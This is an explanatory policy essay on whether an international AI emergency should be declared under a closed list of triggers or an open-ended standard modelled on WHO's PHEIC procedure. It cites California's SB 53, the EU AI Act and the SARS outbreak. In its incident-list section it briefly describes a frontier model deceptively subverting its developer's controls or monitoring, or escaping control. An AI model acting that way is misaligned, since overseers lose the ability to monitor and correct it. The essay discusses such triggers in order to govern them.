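# Closed Lists and Open-Ended Standards for Declaring an International AI Emergency

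## What an international emergency declaration is, and how health law makes one

An international AI emergency declaration would be a formal finding by an authorized body that an event involving artificial intelligence calls for a coordinated response from several states. Nobody has ever made one. The usual model comes from public health, where the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC).

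Anyone drafting an AI equivalent has to decide how to write its criteria. A closed list would allow a declaration only for capabilities, types of incident or levels of harm that states had named in advance, such as an AI system that copies itself onto servers abroad or an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid. An open-ended standard, like the one for a PHEIC, would describe an emergency's qualities in general terms and let the decision-maker judge whether an event has them. Few authors defend a purely closed list or a purely open-ended standard, so much of the argument comes from laws and proposals written for other purposes.

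In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, imagines a morning on which card payments fail, ambulances drive to the wrong addresses and people no longer trust the emergency broadcasts. He expects the first signs of an AI emergency to look like an ordinary outage or security failure. People would learn only later, if at all, that an AI system had played a material part. If this happened in several countries at once, each government would see only part of it, and someone would have to decide whether the parts together amounted to an international emergency.

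### Detection, notification, declaration, response

People often run four different steps together when they talk about "responding to an AI crisis".

Detection means noticing that something is wrong and forming a view of what it is. The International Health Regulations (IHR), treaty-like rules that bind 196 countries, require every government to maintain the capacity to do this for disease, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. For AI, by contrast, private companies control most of the information about what systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) noted in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House.

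Notification means reporting the event to a designated body. A government that finds a possible PHEIC on its territory must tell WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The report gives the facts to someone who can decide whether the event is a PHEIC, without committing anyone to that conclusion.

A declaration is an authorised body's finding that an event calls for a coordinated international response. The response is everything that governments, companies and international organisations then do about the event, from sharing samples to closing borders (or, for AI, from patching software to shutting down a model).

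The steps need not come in that order. Article 6 of the IHR requires a notifying state to report any health measures it has already taken, so the drafters evidently expected some response to start before a declaration. Article 9 lets WHO consider reports from sources other than governments, though it must first try to verify them with the state concerned, so a government's silence does not rule out a declaration. A declaration can also come on time, or nearly on time, and produce little coordination. WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020, but governments then managed the pandemic through widely different national policies, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount. Better criteria for declaring an emergency would not have made those policies more coordinated.

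### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a closed list, from open-ended standards. A rule's content is fixed in advance, while a standard gets much of its content when somebody applies it.

A town council can use a rule or a standard to tell a lifeguard when to close a beach. "Close the beach when waves exceed two metres" is a rule. The council has decided the threshold in advance, so the lifeguard only has to measure. "Close the beach when swimming is unsafe" is a standard. The council has set the goal, but the lifeguard must decide on the day what counts as unsafe. The two instructions lead to different decisions on a calm day with a strong undertow, or on a day of large waves when only experienced surfers are in the water.

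Most laws fall between these two extremes. A council could list wave height, lightning and sharks, then add "or any similar danger", which lawyers would call a general clause. Or it could keep the broad standard and tell the lifeguard what to consider before deciding. The health regulations take this second approach.

### What counts as a PHEIC

States adopted the PHEIC category in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. The older regulations had covered only named diseases, six in 1969 and eventually three, as the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) noted in *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The definition that replaced the list is in Article 1 and has four parts.

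A declaration requires an "extraordinary event". The Regulations define "event" as a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. "Disease" covers any illness or medical condition that could significantly harm humans, "irrespective of origin or source", so an event involving a natural virus, an engineered virus or a toxic chemical can qualify. The Regulations do not define "extraordinary", and they set no minimum number of cases, deaths or affected countries.

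The event must also pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease. A "public health risk" is a likelihood of harm, so the Director-General does not have to wait for the disease to cross a border. But an outbreak with no prospect of spreading abroad does not meet the definition, even if it kills many people.

The event must also "potentially require a coordinated international response". Because of the word "potentially", this condition is met if the event may need such a response, even if nobody has shown that national measures have failed or that international coordination would succeed.

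The remaining part of the definition, which is easy to miss, is that someone must have determined through the procedure in the Regulations that the event has these features. An outbreak can be extraordinary, dangerous to neighbouring countries and in obvious need of coordination, and still not be a PHEIC, because the Director-General has not yet determined that it is one. The term confers a legal status as well as describing an event. Copying the wording for AI without also choosing who makes the determination would leave out part of the definition.

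### Who decides, and on what basis

Article 12 gives the decision to the Director-General alone. If the Director-General's preliminary view is that a PHEIC is occurring, he or she must consult the state where the event is happening. If the two agree, the Director-General asks a group of outside experts, the Emergency Committee, what measures WHO should recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also gives its views on whether the event is a PHEIC, and the Director-General then makes the final decision.

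Five considerations are compulsory:

- information from the states concerned;
- the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which governments use when deciding whether to notify;
- the advice of the Emergency Committee;
- scientific principles and the available evidence;
- an assessment of the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

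The Regulations do not weight these factors or set a score that determines the decision. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice but may decide against it.

The committee is therefore strictly advisory. The Director-General picks its members from a standing roster, considering the expertise the event requires and geographical balance. The Director-General also supplies the committee's agenda and information. The committee elects its own chair and writes a short report after each meeting. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may also present its case to the committee, but it may not ask for a delay to do so, and it has no veto.

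The Director-General may lawfully overrule the expert committee, and the main restraint on doing so is publicity. Article 49 requires the Director-General to send all states the determination, the supporting evidence, and the committee's composition and views, and then to make this information public.

### Notifying is a separate test

The criteria for notifying WHO and those for declaring a PHEIC are different texts, and proposals to copy "the WHO criteria" for AI sometimes fail to distinguish them.

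A government decides whether to notify WHO of an event by using the Annex 2 instrument, which combines named diseases with four general questions to identify events that *may* constitute a PHEIC. The Director-General decides whether an event *does* constitute one, using the definition in Article 1 and the five considerations in Article 12, one of which is the Annex 2 instrument. An event can therefore satisfy the instrument without being a PHEIC. A reporting test should catch more events than a declaring test, because an unnecessary report to WHO does far less harm than an unnecessary international alarm.

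For AI, states could combine the two approaches, using a fairly mechanical list to decide what companies and governments must report and a broad standard to decide what counts as an emergency.

### What a declaration does

Once a PHEIC exists, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. These can cover people, goods and vehicles, and range from advising no special measures to refusing entry to affected travellers. Exit screening and contact tracing fall in between. The recommendations should not restrict trade or intrude on individuals more than reasonable alternatives would, and they lapse unless the Director-General renews them.

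Article 1 describes temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice". Under Article 43, a state may adopt stricter measures of its own. If those measures significantly disrupt international traffic, the state must give WHO a public health rationale, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. The Regulations contain no penalty for a state that declines to do so.

WHO normally does not share what a state has told it in a notification with other states, but the declaration of a PHEIC is one of the conditions that allow it to do so. After a declaration, WHO must coordinate international response activities and help countries obtain medicines, vaccines and other health products. It may offer further assistance, including experts to assess the situation on site. Other agreements can also attach consequences to a declaration. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in 2025, has no declaration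 procedure of its own and relies on the one in Article 12.

WHO's powers are also limited. It cannot close a border or keep one open, and it cannot send a team into a country that refuses one. The duty to share technical files on a medical product applies only if the manufacturer has consented. Wilkinson and colleagues list the lack of enforcement mechanisms among the reasons WHO could not become an effective coordinator during COVID-19.

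An AI declaration on the same pattern would not shut down any model or open any company's records. States that wanted those powers would have to write them separately. The powers they attach to the declaration should affect how they draft its criteria, because a loose standard is easier to accept when the result is advice than when it is a compulsory shutdown.

### The pandemic emergency tier

In 2024 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, added a higher level of alert within the PHEIC category, called a "pandemic emergency". The Director-General first determines that a PHEIC exists, then considers the same five matters to decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency.

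The event must be a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused, which excludes chemical and radiological events from this tier even when they qualify as PHEICs. It must also meet all of these conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of causing it;
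- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action, across the whole of government and society.

This is a much more demanding test. A pandemic emergency must require coordination, while a PHEIC need only *potentially* require it, and the PHEIC definition doesn't mention overloaded health systems or economic disruption. But the test is still an open-ended standard, because it doesn't specify how many countries make a spread "wide" or how much disruption is "substantial". The words "high risk" also allow a declaration before the worst has happened.

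The new pandemic emergency tier adds little new power under the Regulations themselves. The articles on assistance and temporary recommendations refer to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency" and treat the two alike. The tier's main effect under the Regulations is to send a stronger warning. Member states rejected a proposal for a lower-level alert, an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC but still need WHO's recommendations.

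Not every country has accepted the tier. The 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025 and, by WHO's count, apply to 182 of the 196 parties. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, rejected them.

### Can anyone declare an AI emergency?

As of late 2026, no treaty or international body appears to have a specific power to declare an international AI emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing in March, surveyed the UN, the OECD, the EU, the G20 and other forums and concluded that none yet looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis. They suggested that the UN's digital technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to AI-driven shocks, but these powers do not exist yet.

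Existing powers would cover some AI emergencies. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen, the Director-General could declare a PHEIC because of the resulting disease, whatever its origin. Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council find a threat to the peace and does not exclude AI events, but it contains no criteria written for AI, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision. Neither power would help much with a failure that spreads through payment systems and that nobody regards as a threat to peace.

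The most visible new arrangement concerns the notification step. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents, although their leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The two governments used different terms for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes a White House statement about "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI) and a Chinese statement about "AI incidents".

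On 10 November, the AI incident channel between the US and China was still a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). In a speech that day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each country would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to a fuller account by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). That would be valuable, but the other 190 or so governments would have to wait to be told, and no third party would assess the incident.

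Even the notifications may contain little, because governments can only pass on warnings they have received. Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Spanish-language column for Project Syndicate, that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

Some national emergency systems are further along. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase framework (prevent, warn, respond, recover) to advanced AI, although the mechanisms for the first two phases were still under development. An alert under such a system would be a national decision, made only on that country's behalf.

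"AI emergency of international concern" is therefore a label based on the health model, with no legal force of its own. Truby does not use the phrase, but his proposed definition of an "AI emergency" shows how that model might be adapted to AI. The term would be limited to extraordinary events that arise from the development, use or failure of AI and threaten serious harm across borders on a scale no country could handle alone. The requirement that the harm exceed any one country's capacity makes this definition stricter than that of a PHEIC and closer to that of a pandemic emergency. It is more permissive about evidence, since it would also cover events in which AI is only a suspected cause, or one of several plausible ones. That breadth is necessary if the first hours of an AI emergency look like an ordinary outage. But "international spread of disease" limits WHO's power to the field of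 health, and suspected involvement of AI is a much weaker limit, since people may soon plausibly suspect AI in almost any large technical failure.

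## The case for a closed list of triggers

A closed list would set a much firmer limit than Truby's definition, because a suspicion that AI was involved would not be enough to declare an emergency. The arguments for such a list come mainly from company safety policies, incident-reporting laws and a campaign for AI prohibitions.

### What states and companies would gain

The main attraction of a closed list is informed consent. Before signing, a government can read every situation in which the international body could act. This matters most to governments that distrust such bodies. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue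 on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

A closed list is meant to prevent that kind of drift, because officials cannot add an entry on their own. UN members took the same approach in 2005, when they limited the "responsibility to protect" to four named crimes. But neither Trump nor Kratsios has asked for a list, and an administration that objects to any global governance might reject a short list as readily as a broad standard.

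A list would also help the official who makes the declaration resist pressure. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November 2026 that two countries and a few companies have the capacity to weaponise AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. An emergency involving a leading model would therefore often embarrass the United States or China. The official could respond to either government's objections by pointing to an entry on the list, instead of having to defend a personal judgement as an open-ended standard would require. A list would also make it harder for the official to favour a powerful government by ignoring an event that plainly matched an entry, or by declaring an emergency over a rival's failure that matched none.

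Companies could prepare for listed events. A developer that knew the theft of its model would be a trigger could install monitoring to detect it, decide whom to call and rehearse its response. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) contains some of this reasoning. State officials reviewing which developers the law should cover must consider whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply. They must also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. Those instructions concern who has to comply, but they would suit emergency triggers equally well.

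The remaining advantage is speed, because states can agree in advance how to respond to a listed event instead of negotiating during the crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommended that the US government prepare plans for specific AI scenarios, with "triggers" for activating them, and hold regular drills. That proposal was largely domestic, but governments could likewise commit to exchanging technical data within hours of a listed event. If the list came with no agreed response, governments would declare an emergency sooner but would still have to negotiate what to do.

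### Capability lists

The entries on a list could be of three kinds: things an AI model can do, things that have happened, or amounts of harm.

Capability lists come from the AI industry. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces the lists' logic to the "if-then commitments" described by the analyst Holden Karnofsky: "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Karnofsky argued that people could make such commitments without agreeing on whether the danger was imminent. That would be useful in diplomacy, because a government that considers self-replicating AI a fantasy gives up little by agreeing on what should happen if it appears.

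Twelve companies had published policies of this type by December 2025. Anthropic's includes thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each company tests its models, and its policy calls for stronger safeguards when a result is above the threshold.

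Zhang and colleagues propose building such thresholds into China's four-phase emergency framework. The framework comes from the country's Emergency Response Law, and officials have used it for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks. In the prevention phase, developers would announce which dangerous capabilities they would test for, which results would cross a threshold and which safeguards would follow. In the monitoring phase, they would run the tests at set intervals. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on a model's development or release.

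Zhang and colleagues use "emergency" for the catastrophe itself, not for the crossing of a threshold, and they compare their thresholds to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. If the same thresholds governed an international declaration, a test result could create an emergency before anyone had been hurt. Governments would gain time to act, which is the best reason to want a capability list. But they might also face a new emergency whenever the leading models improved, assuming they could agree that a model had crossed a threshold. Whether one had was already disputed in 2026.

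Twenty AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds and publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so, by the count Zhang and colleagues cite. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, feared that giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step prompts action. A fixed threshold guards against that, but only if the people it constrains cannot change it. An international list would at least prevent any one company from changing the threshold on its own.

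Governments have come closest to endorsing capability triggers in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched in September. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that would, among other things, convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The call doesn't define those thresholds. Its 22 original signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. States may find it easier to make a meeting automatic than a declaration, because a meeting is a much milder consequence.

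### Incident lists

Two laws contain lists of incidents in enacted text. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "critical safety incident" under its reporting rules is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
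- harm from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk", a term the law defines separately;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. In *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), the European Union defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

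- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Californian list mostly covers what goes wrong with a model, while the European one covers effects on people and things. The European list is therefore broader, because any malfunction of any AI system can be the cause. But every entry on it requires an effect that has already occurred. California's entry on deception does not, so officials could learn that a model is evading its developer's monitoring before the model has hurt anyone.

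In an international closed list, a few words could determine whether anyone had the power to declare an emergency. SB 53, for example, defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for reporting and once for whistleblower protection. The reporting definition counts the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, while the whistleblower definition also counts theft that results in property damage. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts and nobody was injured, the theft entry would cover the event only in the whistleblower definition.

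### Harm thresholds

SB 53 also gives the clearest example of a threshold based on the size of the harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage.

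Besides a quantity of harm, the definition requires that the model be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A numerical threshold does not depend on the technology, so it does not need updating when a new kind of model appears. Governments with very different views of AI can all count casualties, and they might even agree on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they note is consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's disaster relief plan. Chinese guidelines for generative AI services, which the standards committee TC260 issued in 2025, also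 sort incidents by both type and severity, using ten categories and four levels.

The drawback is that if the body has to count 50 casualties before it can act, it will declare the emergency after much of the harm has occurred. SB 53 partly avoids this by defining a *risk* of that much harm, but someone then has to estimate the risk, which makes the threshold somewhat less precise.

### From reporting to declaring

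SB 53 and the AI Act are reporting laws, and their lists do not give anyone the power to declare a domestic or international emergency. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred, normally within 15 days. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim is to create an early-warning system that helps those authorities spot harmful patterns.

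Several things would have to change before such a list could govern an international declaration.

The entries on a closed list would have to be narrower than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which can cover a single death in one country. It is sensible to require a report of such a death, but not to declare an international emergency each time. Each entry would therefore need to require some minimum scale and some danger to other states.

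Someone other than the developer would also have to establish the facts. Under SB 53, the developer discovers the incident and explains why it qualifies. If an international body relied on the developer or its home government in the same way, either could prevent a declaration by keeping quiet. The body would need other sources of information, as WHO has, and a way to check them. It would also need the information much sooner than SB 53's deadline of 15 days after discovery.

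California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and state officials will publish only anonymised annual summaries. They may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments or international bodies. A declaration on the WHO model comes with published evidence, and companies willing to report in confidence may object to that publication.

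The largest change would be in the consequences of omitting a type of incident. If a reporting law omits one, the company may not tell officials about it, but they keep their other powers. If a closed list for declarations omits it, the international body cannot declare an emergency, even if it knows everything about the event.

### The campaign for red lines

The best-known demand for an international AI list is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN on 22 September 2025. It urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" and have them operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).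 The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the call.

The call itself names no specific red lines. The accompanying suggestions included bans on giving AI direct control of nuclear arsenals, on lethal autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance, according to a news summary, *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026*. Leaving specific lines out of the call was probably good campaigning, since it is easier to recruit 200 signatories for the idea of a list than for its entries. But it left governments to negotiate the entries, which is the hardest part.

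A red line in this sense is a prohibition, while a trigger is a condition for starting a response. People often use one term for both. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, use "red-lines" for prohibited capabilities or uses in one recommendation and for conditions for activating an emergency plan in another. States could make the breach of a prohibition a trigger, but the two lists would not naturally match. A government that gave an AI system control of its missiles would have crossed a red line by a policy decision, perhaps without any incident, and declaring an emergency would amount to accusing that government. An accidental failure that spread through several countries' hospitals might need a coordinated response even if it breached no prohibition.

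By late November 2026 governments were not close to the agreement that the campaign wanted, though the idea had gained some support. In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Later that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

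The texts that governments produced were weaker. The Paris Call on AI safety, which companies and governments signed on 9 November, contains promises on independent testing, reporting serious incidents and mechanisms for shutting models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that it lacked teeth. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, a timetable that runs well past the campaign's deadline. His technology envoy had already said that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

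Advocates of a closed list cannot assume that states would write it quickly. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two more years discussing a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the suggested lines, without committing themselves to binding rules. A campaigner quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) pointed out that the talks were in their fourteenth year. Emergency triggers should be easier to negotiate than weapons bans, because states give up less.

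### Keeping a list up to date

Any list of AI dangers will become outdated, and defenders of such lists usually answer that states can revise them. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of proposals by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) for the 2025 Paris summit, develops this answer furthest, although its thresholds are for regulating AI rather than declaring emergencies. It recommends starting with a limit on the computing power used in training and rough thresholds for capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, replicate itself or improve its own code. Governments would refine these as the science improved. The regular international AI summits would handle revisions at first, and a more formal body might take over later. CFG argues that imperfect thresholds now would protect the public better than having none while waiting for certainty. It adds that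 fields such as radiology and food safety already use interim limits based on expert consensus.

A list of emergency triggers could be updated faster than an ordinary treaty, because dozens of parliaments would not have to ratify each change. For example, an expert panel might review the list every six months, and each new entry could take effect after 60 days unless a third of the member states objected.

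Critics can reply that even 60 days is too long if the unlisted event is happening today. States would have to agree on a new entry while still arguing about what had happened and whose company was responsible. Every government would also know which case the new entry was for, so they would in effect be voting on the declaration itself, through a slower procedure than an open-ended standard would require.

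Health law gives little reason to expect that a list of triggers could be amended quickly. Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every state that does not reject them in time, which is a fairly quick method for a treaty. Even so, the 2024 amendments took more than a year to come into force, and the United States rejected them. If a major AI power rejected a new trigger in the same way, different countries would be bound by different lists.

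Defenders of lists can answer that the amendments should be made before anyone needs them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, commits developers to defining at least one tier of risk for capabilities that no current model has. Drafters of an emergency list could likewise include events that have never occurred. They would have to require this explicitly, because it does not happen by default. SB 53 provides for an annual review, starting by January 2027, of which models and developers it covers, but not of its list of incidents.

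Making the list faster to amend can also weaken governments' consent. If experts can add a trigger that binds every government that fails to object, a government signing the original agreement cannot know everything it is agreeing to. Requiring each state's approval would restore that certainty, but the list would then change about as slowly as any other treaty.

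## The case for an open-ended standard

An open-ended standard could cover an AI danger that nobody foresaw when states signed the agreement, so they would not have to amend it during a crisis. Truby makes the most direct proposal for such a standard in a TIME op-ed. He argues that governments do not need a new agency because existing international rules already contain the parts of an emergency system. Besides the health regulations, he cites nuclear accident treaties that require rapid notification when radiation could cross a border, telecommunications agreements that clear legal obstacles to emergency satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions that give police forces round-the-clock contact points. Of these, only the health regulations let anyone declare an international emergency, so the case for a broad standard depends heavily on how comparable AI emergencies are to disease outbreaks.

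### Truby's definition beside the PHEIC

| Element | PHEIC | Proposed AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Extraordinary | Extraordinary |
| Cause | Any origin or source | Development, use or malfunction of AI, including suspected involvement |
| Harm | Disease | Any severe harm |
| Reach | Risk to other states through international spread | Risk of harm across borders |
| Need for other states | May require a coordinated response | Exceeds any single country's capacity to cope |
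| Decision-maker | Part of the definition | Not part of the definition |

Truby's definition limits emergencies by their cause, not by the kind of harm as the PHEIC definition does. Doctors can see that people are ill before they know why, and the Director-General can declare a PHEIC on that basis. Proving that AI caused an emergency might take investigators weeks, so Truby's definition also covers suspected AI involvement.

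It isn't clear how strong the suspicion would have to be. Under the definition, it is enough for AI to be a plausible cause. But Truby says governments' playbooks should include criteria for cases where AI involvement is "credibly suspected rather than conclusively proven", which sounds stricter. If a blackout hit three countries whose grid operators all used AI to forecast demand, AI would immediately be a plausible cause. A credible suspicion would need further evidence, such as logs in which the forecasting system gave absurd figures just before the blackout. The looser test would be reasonable for asking governments and companies for information, while the stricter one seems better suited to declaring an emergency.

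States could avoid the problem by leaving AI out of the definition and covering any severe failure of digital systems that crosses borders. That would be closer to the health model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. Under such a definition, nobody would have needed to ask whether AI was involved. But governments would also be giving an international body a say over ordinary software failures, and fewer of them might agree to that.

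Acting on suspicion is also riskier for some measures than for others. Truby's examples include switching critical infrastructure to manual control and slowing high-risk AI services. Manual control may help whether a model or a hacker caused the trouble. Slowing AI services helps much less if AI did not cause it, and could do harm if hospitals or engineers are relying on those services to recover. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post by a humanitarian worker, similarly notes that malfunctions, malicious use and cascading technical failures may need different responses, but it repeats some of Truby's wording, so it is weak evidence of independent agreement. A body could reasonably declare an emergency on suspicion and still wait for evidence before recommending measures against a particular model.

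The requirement that an event exceed "any single country's capacity to cope" is also ambiguous. It could mean the capacity of each affected country, or of every country, including the most capable. If a failure overwhelmed several small states but the United States could fix it alone, it would qualify only on the first reading. That reading seems closer to what Truby wants, since he argues that a UN system should help countries without advanced AI capacity.

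### Triggers inside the standard

Truby's standard is only partly open. He wants governments to agree on a common set of triggers and a basic severity scale, so that officials know when to escalate a routine incident to an international alert. He expects that most incidents will never reach that level.

He does not say what should happen when an event meets the definition but none of the triggers. If a declaration requires a trigger, the triggers are a closed list and the definition adds little. If officials use the triggers only to decide when to start an assessment, or when they may presume that an emergency exists, the standard stays open. The second reading fits his argument better, because he wants governments to be able to act before they understand what has happened.

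His second TIME op-ed, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, leans further towards specific conditions. According to the summary by the Centre for International Law, NUS, it calls for a UN-backed framework with clear warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures. Triggers are easier to write for a known danger, and governments will want to know in advance what would justify a step as serious as shutting down a system.

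### The disease list and SARS

The best historical argument for an open-ended standard is that health officials tried a closed list first. The 1969 International Health Regulations covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever, and by 1981 amendments had cut the list to the first three. The regulations set out what governments had to report about these diseases and limited what other countries could do to travellers and goods in response. The purpose was to control disease while keeping governments from damaging trade out of fear.

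The list shrank while new diseases kept appearing. Scientists identified Ebola in 1976 and doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but the regulations did not require governments to report either one. In 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a revision. It was still unfinished when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China:

- **November 2002:** The first known patients fell ill in Guangdong province.
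- **February 2003:** After WHO asked about rumours of an outbreak, China reported 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.
- **March 2003:** WHO issued a global alert on the 12th. Three days later it named the disease and published emergency travel advice.
- **April 2003:** WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. China admitted that Beijing had far more cases than officials had reported, and dismissed its health minister and the city's mayor.
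- **July 2003:** WHO announced that it had contained the outbreak. More than 8,000 people had caught SARS and 774 had died.

States adopted the revised regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in 2007. The PHEIC standard replaced the three-disease list as the basis for international action, and recommendations tailored to each event replaced the fixed maximum measures.

### What SARS proves

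When the SARS outbreak began, the disease had no name and nobody had identified the virus, so it could not have been on the list of diseases that countries had to report. China therefore had no duty under the regulations to report it, however many people fell ill. An AI list that named particular models, techniques or attacks could miss a new threat in the same way.

China might not have reported sooner under an open-ended standard. Local officials feared economic damage, the country was in the middle of a leadership change, and under Chinese rules information about outbreaks was secret until the health ministry released it. A broader duty to report would have removed one excuse for silence but left those motives in place. Governments had also concealed outbreaks of cholera, which was on the list, because they feared losing trade and tourists. Companies and governments would have similar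 reasons to keep quiet about AI incidents, whether states adopted a closed list or an open-ended standard.

The old list also did not stop WHO from raising the alarm about SARS. WHO issued its alert and travel advice two years before the PHEIC category existed. The 2005 revision gave this kind of action a legal basis and a procedure, which are worth having, but SARS is weaker evidence that an organisation cannot act without such a standard.

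A better list might have caught SARS as well. An entry for "severe respiratory illness of unknown cause spreading across borders" would have covered it without naming the virus. WHO tested reporting by syndrome (a group of symptoms) in the late 1990s and dropped the idea, partly because it could not match each syndrome to fixed control measures. This would matter less for an AI agreement that left measures to be decided after the declaration. States could list "simultaneous, unexplained failure of payment systems in several countries" without naming a cause. SARS is therefore a strong argument against lists of specific threats, but a much weaker one against lists of effects, like the one in the EU's AI Act.

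### Planning for dangers nobody can predict

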